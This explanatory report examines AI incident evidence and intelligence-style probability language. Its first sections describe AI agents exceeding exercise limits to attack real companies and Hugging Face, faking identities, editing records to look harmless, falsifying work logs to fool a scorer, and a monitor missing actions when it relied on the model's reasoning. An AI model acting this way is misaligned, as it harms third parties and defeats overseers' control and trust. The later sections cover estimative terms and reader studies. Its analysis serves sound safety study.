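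The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Acknowledgement of possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent when testers described the question as a private note. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and testers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent.

Anthropic then edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points:

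| Model | Edit | Behaviour without the edit | Behaviour with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% acted outside the exercise | About 45% |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with a fictitious one | 5.5% backed off within ten turns | 0% |
| Internal research model | Inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real | 5.5% backed off | 100% |
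| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | 69% engaged the real target | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the target that access was not permitted | 69% engaged | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction prohibiting access | 69% engaged | 0% |

With the added signs, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model acted outside the exercise as often as before. If it had acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have done so less often. Either that belief mattered little, or the added signs changed the model's words but not whatever guided its actions.

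Mythos 5 did, however, take account of whether it was acting on real systems. When a line explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, it stopped publishing by its original route in every rerun, although in 22 per cent it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. The results therefore support saying that it took a risk it could recognise, but not that it meant to harm real companies. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task.

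Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the text from these tools described the environment as real. That text can include made-up content, so Anthropic rightly treats this as weak evidence.

The edits are most informative for Opus 4.7. It usually acknowledged that its target was a real company, but also said that it had permission. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed its behavior, whereas adding a notice that it lacked permission changed it substantially. A report can fairly say that Opus 4.7 knowingly attacked a real company, but not that it knowingly did so without permission. The model had assumed it had permission, and when testers asked who had granted it, it admitted every time that it had none.

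The internal research model stopped of its own accord after recognising a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. The original outcome may therefore have been due to chance rather than good intentions. The rate rose to 100 per cent when the testers put the conclusion into the model's own reasoning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model tends to continue in line with what it has apparently just written.

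All these reruns began partway through an attack, so some of the misbehaviour may come from the model continuing what it had been doing. Anthropic tried to avoid this by building a simulated version from scratch. But in every run there in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it correctly described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Consistent behaviour in simulations therefore doesn't show what it would do if it recognised that its victims were real.

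Taking a model's stated beliefs at face value can also weaken safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### AISI's 122 runs

The incident that AISI discovered in July 2026 provides strong evidence about what the models did but much weaker evidence about what they believed. AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

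In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. No one had instructed it to deceive anyone. Steps so well suited to getting the code approved are hard to explain except as an attempt to do so.

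AISI calls the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task". That may be how the tendency arose, but within the run the agent used the fake identities as a means of winning approval. AISI is more careful about what the agent believed, and says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it was still trying to deceive, but not necessarily to deceive a real person.

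The nine Mythos 5 runs are also weaker evidence of a consistent aim than they appear. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, but this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs an agent overstepped those limits even though it had the information it needed to solve the task properly.

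### Motive in the Hugging Face break-in

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents hacking problems, some of them impossible, and told them to use one specified flaw in each. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

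Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason. Getting information about the automated scorer, or access to it, was listed as a reason for 97 agents, getting solutions or records of other attempts for 89, and helping other agents for 21. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main reason for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

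The agents' behaviour supports the scorer explanation. They worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but they spent days looking for ways to falsify the record of their work. They thought the scorer would check that record to see whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so only the agents' false belief explains the effort, which is good evidence that the belief was guiding them.

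It is also reasonable to say that many agents knowingly exceeded their instructions. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The evidence for deliberate concealment is stronger for automated checks than for people. Agents often reasoned about getting past the scorer and automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people.

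That last finding is less certain. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made its summaries too charitable. The investigators also could not run the internal OpenAI model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. So they could not change the model's apparent beliefs and observe how it behaved, as Anthropic had done with its own models.

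### Misalignment without an observable act

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines misalignment by the model's internal state, as a "latent property of a specific computation" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*). A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models, and if the computation influences the model's output or plausibly could.

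An honest mistake doesn't count as misalignment, however much damage it does. A model that schemes within a single step of its internal processing is misaligned even if its answer looks harmless. Whether an act counts as misalignment can therefore depend entirely on why the model did it. According to Anthropic's July account, Mythos 5 had made an honest error about its surroundings, which would not count. According to the later account, its reasoning was biased and reckless, which does count, although the acts and the damage were the same.

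A definition that does not require an observable act is useful for thinking about hidden dangers, but behavioural tests alone cannot show whether a model meets it. Anthropic answers that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on LessWrong, describes these as abilities to "intentionally undermine" the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If models cannot hide serious misalignment, then finding none is evidence that there is none. Much of Anthropic's case would fail if models could hide it, including the low values Anthropic puts into its risk formula, which a later section covers.

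thezvi objects that a model may sometimes have good reasons to break a law or a rule, and the definition should allow for them. He also passes on a point from the AI researcher Nate Soares, that a model could cause disaster by being careless when it launches other agents, without any misaligned computation of its own. A low estimate of misalignment risk therefore does not cover accidents, though many readers will assume that it does.

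### The lesson of the chimpanzee

In the 1970s several research teams reported that apes had learned to use language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and concluded that much of Nim's signing imitated what his teachers had just signed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, argues that research on AI scheming risks the same errors: attributing human traits too readily, relying on striking anecdotes, and working without a clear theory. Writing that a model "wants" or "knows" something can assume a conclusion that no experiment has tested, as in Anthropic's July statement about what its models believed.

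The usual reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may attribute beliefs and aims to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour. People can predict that a chess computer will protect its queen without settling whether it has a mind. By this standard, "Opus 4.7 believed it had permission" is a useful description, because it leads readers to expect that a notice refusing access will restrain the model and that proof of a real company will not. "Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation" is less useful, because it leads readers to expect that signs of reality would restrain the model, when only an outright statement did.

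Part of Mythos 5's behaviour is better described without mental terms. When testers reminded it which systems were within the exercise, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". Readers can predict from this description that a warning will soon wear off, without inferring, as they might from "knowingly", that the model weighed the harm and chose to go on.

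## Likelihood and confidence in intelligence standards

Intelligence analysts often know what a rival state can do but usually have to judge what it will do, and their readers must act on that judgement. Since the 1950s analysts have argued about how to put such judgements into words. The United States and Britain now each have an official estimative language, a fixed vocabulary for expressing probability and confidence.

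### A serious possibility

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent put them at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence, and their figures ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

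Kent wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the second discovery perhaps troubled him more than the first. The board's members had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about the judgement it expressed.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to tie words to numbers. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but this drew finer distinctions than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and kept five grades:

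| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The scale has holes, the largest between 12 and 20 per cent.

Kent reserved "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned modifiers in front of it. The word covers everything between impossibility and certainty. "Serious possibility" sounds like a high probability, but it doesn't commit the writer to one.

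Kent listed "could" as a synonym for "possible" and added in a footnote that analysts also used it as shorthand for a capability. "The Soviets could develop" a certain radar might mean only that they had the ability to develop it, with no evidence that they were using that ability. Kent called the two usages close but not identical. A sentence such as "the model could attack hardened networks" has the same ambiguity.

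Kent's list also includes "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", which means odds of about three to one. OpenAI said it "now believed" Astra met the Critical threshold, then dropped the verb two days later. On Kent's scale, that would be a large change. OpenAI uses no such scale, so readers cannot tell whether the company meant anything by the change.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that fixed terms gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully an analyst expressed it, and Kent admitted that they had a point. In the same issue of the CIA's journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. Even specialists who defined their terms did so differently. When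 photo-interpreters called a building a "possible" missile site, they meant that this was more likely than any other explanation, which Kent would have called "probable".

### If the weatherman can

Kent never got the whole intelligence community to accept his chart, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, later printed it inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976, the agency also put percentages into the text of some reports. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the idea to two generals who thought that if weather forecasters could give numbers, intelligence analysts could too. The analysts put a letter from A to C beside each percentage to show their confidence in the source material, so readers saw likelihood and confidence separately.

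At the end of the trial the DIA asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgements in its short notices. It continued to give percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that.

Marchio thinks the trial ended in large part because the officials who had pushed for it left. A 1977 CIA study, based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, found that the numbers had made little impression. Several analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Another analyst recalled that the agency had not consistently checked how often its judgements came true.

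The survey is weak evidence because five in six readers did not answer, and those who did may have been the keenest. It also measured whether people liked the numbers, not whether they understood them better. The failure to check forecasts against outcomes seems the most serious flaw. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain can check whether it rains on seven in ten such days, but without that check a percentage is no easier to test than a word. AI developers can check their forecasts more easily because they can compare a forecast rate with real traffic within weeks, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

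Analysts were still reluctant to use numbers after the trial. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes research on Canadian analysts who avoided numbers because they feared false precision and because managers could easily use numbers to grade the analysts.

### The estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the American agencies issued a joint estimate. The US Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". It also listed confidence levels for some of its main judgements:

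- *High confidence:* Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons, and could make a nuclear weapon within a year of getting enough fissile material.
- *Moderate confidence:* Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon or enough material for one, but was likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009.
- *Low confidence:* when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share weapons with al-Qaeda.

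The agencies were most confident about what Iraq had and could do, and least confident about what its leader would choose to do. The moderate-confidence item combines several claims, one of them already marked "likely", so a reader cannot tell which claim the rating applies to.

After the war, inspectors found no nuclear programme, no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies' assessments of these programmes "were all wrong". The WMD Commission's *Case Study* examines the aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies judged that Iraq meant them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, reasoning that the tubes could be used in centrifuges and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared. The analysts had taken evidence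 that the tubes could be used in centrifuges as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way.

The commission also found that analysts had shifted the burden of proof and wanted evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Assuming a danger exists until evidence rules it out is a defensible way to choose precautions, for AI models as well as for weapons. But it is a mistake to report that assumption as a finding, as the agencies in effect did.

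The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It wrote that Iraq "may be" pursuing a comprehensive nuclear programme, but that the evidence was inadequate to conclude that it was. The bureau also said it could not predict when Iraq would have a bomb. This was less useful to a planner who wanted a date, but it made clear how little anyone knew.

*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that a Senate committee acknowledged the estimate's many qualifiers but still concluded that the agencies had failed to explain their uncertainties adequately. The WMD Commission found similar faults in the president's daily briefing, whose headlines expressed no doubt. Repeated items on one topic also seemed to confirm each other, even when they all came from the same source. Readers could likewise mistake several news stories about a single AI test for independent evidence.

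Reforms followed in the United States and Britain. Congress's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* led to regular reviews of intelligence reports. Under the U.S. Code, these reviews include whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence". In Britain, the front page of each joint assessment gained a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*.

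The US National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, began printing a box that defined its terms. In the version that Marchio reproduces, "might" means that analysts cannot assess the likelihood. "We cannot rule out" refers to an unlikely or remote event worth mentioning because its consequences would be serious. An intelligence officer who read OpenAI's August statement that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra would therefore have thought the company considered them improbable. But OpenAI had cited strong test performance, and in less than four weeks it judged that Astra had the capabilities.

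### Two scales of seven bands

Directive 203 has set standards for analysis across the American intelligence agencies since 2007. The current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of its two sets of terms. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed the first version of the UK scale, the Probability Yardstick, in the early 2000s. The current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

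| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
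| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

Both scales include "unlikely", but the American band is 25 points wide and the British one about 10. An event with a 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American usage seems riskier, since few people would prepare for something "unlikely" as they would for something with a 42 per cent chance. Kent had noticed the same problem with a 30 per cent chance, where he thought "improbable" would sound much more dismissive than the writer intended.

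Kent wanted to ban phrases like "realistic possibility." Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that, in a large public quiz, people's interpretations of that phrase varied more than those of any other term he tested.

The British bands have gaps between them, for instance from 5 to 10 per cent and from 20 to 25. Defence Intelligence (2023) explains that the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". An analyst judging a foreign leader's plans cannot tell 19 per cent from 21, and a boundary at 20 would suggest that they could. The American bands share endpoints, so an analyst whose estimate is exactly 20 per cent could choose either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

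The gaps between the probability ranges matter little when the analyst has no figure. The UK government says most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and gives this as one reason for using words, but many AI findings do rest on such data. In OpenAI's office and browser tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful side effect in 8.0 per cent of tasks when it had a policy on asking first. That figure falls between the ranges for "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", and is more informative than either phrase.

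An official scale also does not ensure that analysts use it. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited used the Directive 203 framework. He thinks seven bands are too many and would prefer four. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does apply its scale to AI, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

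### What a confidence level describes

Suppose two testers each estimate a 10 per cent chance that a model will mishandle a certain kind of task. One saw 100 failures in 1,000 tasks, and the other saw one failure in ten. Their likelihoods are the same, but the 95 per cent interval is about 8 to 12 per cent for the first tester and below 1 to about 45 per cent for the second. The first tester has better grounds for the estimate, and a confidence level should convey that difference.

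Confidence also covers things that no interval measures, such as whether the tasks resemble real work. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. For AI, the third criterion would often lower the rating, because a new model or better tools can make a careful test obsolete within months.

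The National Intelligence Council's box defines the American levels mainly by the information behind a judgement. High confidence generally means that the information is high-quality or that the question permits a solid answer. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible but not sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence means that it is questionable or fragmentary. The box also states that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong.

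Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Some readers will take "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that the attack is *very* unlikely, although "high" describes the evidence. A hurried reader may remember "high" and "attack". An analyst following the rule would write "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement, because we have several independent sources." Using a separate sentence for confidence also leaves room to explain it. In 2013, after senior officials had complained about confusing confidence statements, the agencies began separating confidence from likelihood in the president's daily briefing.

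Likelihood and confidence are related even when an analyst states them in separate sentences. A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence. But it makes no sense to write with low confidence that Sylvania will *almost certainly* invade, because poor evidence cannot support near-certainty. The same applies to very low likelihoods, so a developer with thin evidence about its model has no basis for calling a disaster almost impossible, unless there is some other strong reason to think so.

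The university's paper, which covers information up to April 2019, mostly describes how badly confidence levels have worked. The 2002 estimate on Iraq used them without clear definitions. The first version of Directive 203 then required analysts to state their confidence but did not define it, so the agencies wrote their own guidance. Most settled on the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions a judgement needed, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them, so two agencies with the same evidence could report different levels in good faith.

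The confusion continued after the 2015 revision, which lists factors on which confidence may depend, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but gives no test for telling high confidence from moderate. Agencies were still rewriting their guidance at the end of 2018, and "moderate" appeared to have become the default. The paper sets out four options (better guidance, a more rigorous concept, a replacement, or leaving things alone) and does not choose between them. A laboratory that adopted "moderate confidence" unchanged would have the same problem. The British statement of the reasons for a rating is probably more useful than the rating itself.

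### Evidence, assumptions and changes of mind

Directive 203 requires analysts to use approved vocabulary and to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgements. The directive defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument; judgements are conclusions drawn from information and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.

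Anthropic's withdrawn account of the Mythos 5 attack shows why it matters to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. The information was that the model had written that its targets were simulated. Anthropic judged that the model attacked because it believed this, which assumed that a model's written reasoning reflects what guides its actions.

The directive also requires analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old information, a gap in knowledge or the nature of the question. The remedy depends on the cause. Testers can run more trials if they are unsure because they ran too few, but repeating the same trials will help very little if they are unsure because the model may have recognised the test.

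Where appropriate, analysts should name indicators, which are developments that would change their judgement if detected. A developer that considers sabotage improbable could state in advance which result would make it reconsider, such as a model hiding a forbidden action from its monitors without being told to. Readers could later check whether the developer did reconsider if that result occurred.

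When a judgement changes, analysts must say so and explain, without boilerplate, which new information or reasoning led to the change. OpenAI's post of 1 September largely met this standard because it described the tests that led the company to move from "cannot rule out" to "now believe". An analyst who then dropped "believe", as OpenAI did in the system card two days later, would also have to say whether the judgement had become firmer or only the wording had changed.

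Under a further rule, analysts must not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. Kent had complained that writers hid behind "apparently" and "suggests". When his office had to publish speculative tables about another country's nuclear stockpile, it printed over them in red that they must not be used without the accompanying warnings, in case the pages were separated.

### One in a thousand and one in a million

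Both scales are coarse at the low probabilities that matter most for AI catastrophes. The lowest American band begins at 1 per cent, so the scale has no term for a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million. On the British scale, both are a "remote chance", as is 5 per cent. If an accident would kill a million people, a "remote chance" of it could therefore mean either 50,000 expected deaths, at 5 per cent, or one, at one in a million.

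Kent's scale had this limit too. He explained that an estimate that Fidel Castro would almost certainly not try to shoot down an American spy plane still left "an appreciable chance", perhaps 5 per cent or less, that Castro would.

Coarse bands can also hide change. On the British scale, a developer whose safeguards cut the chance of a disaster from 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent would have to describe it with the same term as before. So would a developer whose new model raised the chance ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred.

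The right likelihood term also depends on the period or number of uses. Astra's rate of serious flags in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks was 0.063 per cent, which for a single task is a "remote chance" on the British scale. At that rate, the chance of at least one flag over 10,000 independent tasks is about 99.8 per cent, or "almost certain". The American scale covers only 1 to 99 per cent, so it has no term for either figure.

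The scale's designers had good reason not to add separate terms for smaller probabilities. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an invasion is one in a thousand or one in a million, and separate terms would have encouraged analysts to pretend they could. The same problem applies to many AI catastrophes, since no test has come close to measuring such low rates. But that is a reason to admit ignorance, and a reader who sees "remote" cannot tell whether the writer calculated a tiny probability or merely found no evidence of a large one. The directive addresses this outside the scale, by telling analysts to examine alternative hypotheses with particular care when an improbable event could have a high impact, and to discuss the assumptions, likelihood or implications of those hypotheses.

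Anthropic's February rating for sabotage uses the phrase "very low", which is on neither scale. A 1983 American estimate of the Soviet space programme, which Marchio cites, used the phrase for any probability below 10 per cent. By that definition, a disaster with a one in eleven chance of happening would have a "very low" probability. The phrase is even harder to interpret when it describes a risk, because risk usually combines a harm's likelihood and severity, and the reader cannot tell which of the two the writer considered low.

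## How readers interpret probability words and statements of what can happen

Even when an official scale defines what a writer means by "unlikely", readers may interpret the word differently. Psychologists have studied this difference for more than half a century, usually by showing people a phrase or sentence and asking what percentage it conveys. Most of this research concerns words such as "likely" and "possible", but a smaller group of experiments examines "can", the word used in most capability findings.

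### How far apart readers are

*Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) describes a survey in which Kent asked 23 intelligence officers about phrases common in intelligence reports. The officers gave different probabilities for the same phrases, even though they worked with such reports.

Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 native speakers of Dutch what probabilities they attached to 29 phrases. They used neutral sentences about everyday matters, such as whether a hotel is fully booked, because context changes the answers. Wallsten and colleagues had shown in 1986 that people interpret a probability word as meaning a higher probability when the event is common anyway, so "likely" rain in June should suggest a higher probability in Manchester than in Barcelona. Even in neutral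 sentences, the answers ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent for "probable" and from about 20 to 70 per cent for "possible". People agreed much more about "impossible" and "certain".

Expertise made little difference. Of the 881 people, 226 were statisticians or did statistical analyses at least once a month. Their average answer for a phrase was never more than four points from everyone else's, and they too disagreed widely among themselves. A risk report written for technical readers therefore has the same problem as one written for the public.

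For English, 5,174 people gave percentages for 19 phrases in Kucharski's online quiz. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the median for each phrase and the range that contains the middle 80 per cent of answers. These are some of the results:

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
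| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

A British analyst who writes "realistic possibility" means slightly less than an even chance, but the typical reader in the quiz took it to mean slightly more. The upper end of the range for "remote chance" is twenty times its lower end, even though the range looks narrow by comparison.

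"Could" and "might" are the quiz words closest to the wording of capability reports. When Kucharski asked people directly which of the two conveyed a higher probability, they split almost evenly. Axios reported that Astra "could meet" OpenAI's Critical threshold, and readers may have taken "could" to mean a probability such as 40 per cent.

The quiz-takers were volunteers, mostly well-educated native speakers of English from Britain and the United States. A more varied group would probably disagree more, and translation adds more variation. Rakotondravony and colleagues asked 250 people, 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin, to choose phrases for pictures of partly coloured grids of squares. When 40 per cent of the squares were coloured, the Arabic speakers between them used 15 of the 18 available phrases and the Mandarin speakers used 7. Several translated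 phrases also conveyed clearly higher or lower values than their English originals, which matters for any report published in more than one language.

### Pulled towards the middle

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines its probability words in a key. "Very likely" means more than 90 per cent, "likely" more than 66, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words this way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant.

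Only 3 per cent of readers without the key gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of readers who could open the key at any time. This test is strict, since someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85 to 95 per cent fails it. But about half the readers in each group also failed a gentler test, because they thought "very unlikely" meant at least 10 per cent, which put their whole range outside the official one.

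Readers erred towards 50 per cent, taking the high terms too low and the low terms too high. Awkward wording may have contributed. The researchers had reworded some sentences to get enough negative terms, so readers had to judge, for instance, whether it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But they found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term, so the rewording was probably not the main cause.

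*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, also found that readers took the panel's probability words to mean values closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, in 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham Now, a university news site. In *Lost in translation?*, British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the panel's definitions, and Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more.

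The pull is partly arithmetic, because a reader who misjudges a term that means more than 90 per cent has far more room to go too low than too high. Prior beliefs also affect the answers. People who believe in climate change read higher probabilities into predictions of warming than sceptics do. Readers' existing views about the dangers of AI may similarly affect how they interpret a risk report, though these studies did not test that.

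If readers of AI reports also interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writers meant, they will overestimate the chance of a "very unlikely" disaster and underestimate the chance that a safeguard will "very likely" work. Both errors will make the reports more alarming than intended.

Readers don't always interpret probability words as closer to 50 per cent than their official definitions, however, and this depends partly on how extreme those definitions are. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, tested the terms of the American intelligence scale, which gives "likely" a milder meaning than the climate panel does. In sentences from intelligence reports, people's best estimates averaged 29 per cent for "unlikely" and 73 per cent for "likely", both further from 50 per cent than the midpoints of the official bands, 32.5 and 67.5 per cent.

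### Where to put the numbers

Wintle and colleagues tested how a report should show readers its scale of probability terms. They gave 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from public US intelligence reports and assigned each person to one of four formats for showing the scale. They measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20 per cent, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of about 53 per cent.

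| How readers saw the scale | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that opened when the mouse was over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Numbers in the sentence were by far the most effective. The table did little, mainly because people rarely looked at it. Fewer than half of those with a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Overlap among those who opened it was 44 per cent, only slightly better than for the whole group. A glossary at the front of a system card would probably do little for the same reason.

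The climate experiments also found that putting the numbers in the sentence works best, but the gains were smaller. Wintle and colleagues report that in one experiment, 40 per cent of readers' interpretations matched the panel's definitions when the numbers were in the sentence, compared with 27 per cent when readers had a link to the key, which they opened only one time in eight. In another, 30 per cent matched with the numbers in the sentence, 19 per cent with a separate key and 21 per cent with no key. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that the numbers improved understanding in every country studied.

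Wintle and colleagues suggest that the panel's scale is itself confusing because its ranges overlap. "Likely" officially covers 66 to 100 per cent, including the whole range of "very likely", but many readers would assume that it stops at 90.

In the intelligence experiment, nearly a fifth of best estimates fell outside the range even when it was printed beside the term. The experiment may also overstate the benefit of printing the range, because it asked people what the authors meant while the answer was on the screen. Someone who can repeat "5–20%" will not necessarily act on that figure a week later.

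Another approach is to fit the definitions to readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) used people's own interpretations to divide the scale from 0 to 1 among four phrases, and readers understood the result better than the climate panel's version. One way to build such a scale is to put the border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" at the percentage that people assign equally often to both. The definitions then match what more readers already think, but a reader who thinks "unlikely" means 5 per cent will still disagree with one who thinks it means 30.

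Budescu (2016) also advised the climate panel to let authors print a narrower range than the default, such as "likely (65%–75%)", when their evidence is good enough. This would suit AI developers, who often have a measured rate and can calculate an interval for it.

A trial that Wintle and colleagues describe suggests that writers can get used to adding numbers to probability words. From 2004 to 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit put figures after their terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". They resisted at first, but later accepted the figures and paid more attention to the judgements themselves.

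### What a battery can do

The experiments described so far measured how probable an event seems when a report calls it "likely" or "unlikely". Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, studied which events people choose to describe with "can". They showed participants how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and had them complete a sentence about how long a battery will or can last. People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5. They often used "at least" or "about" with "will", and "up to" with "can".

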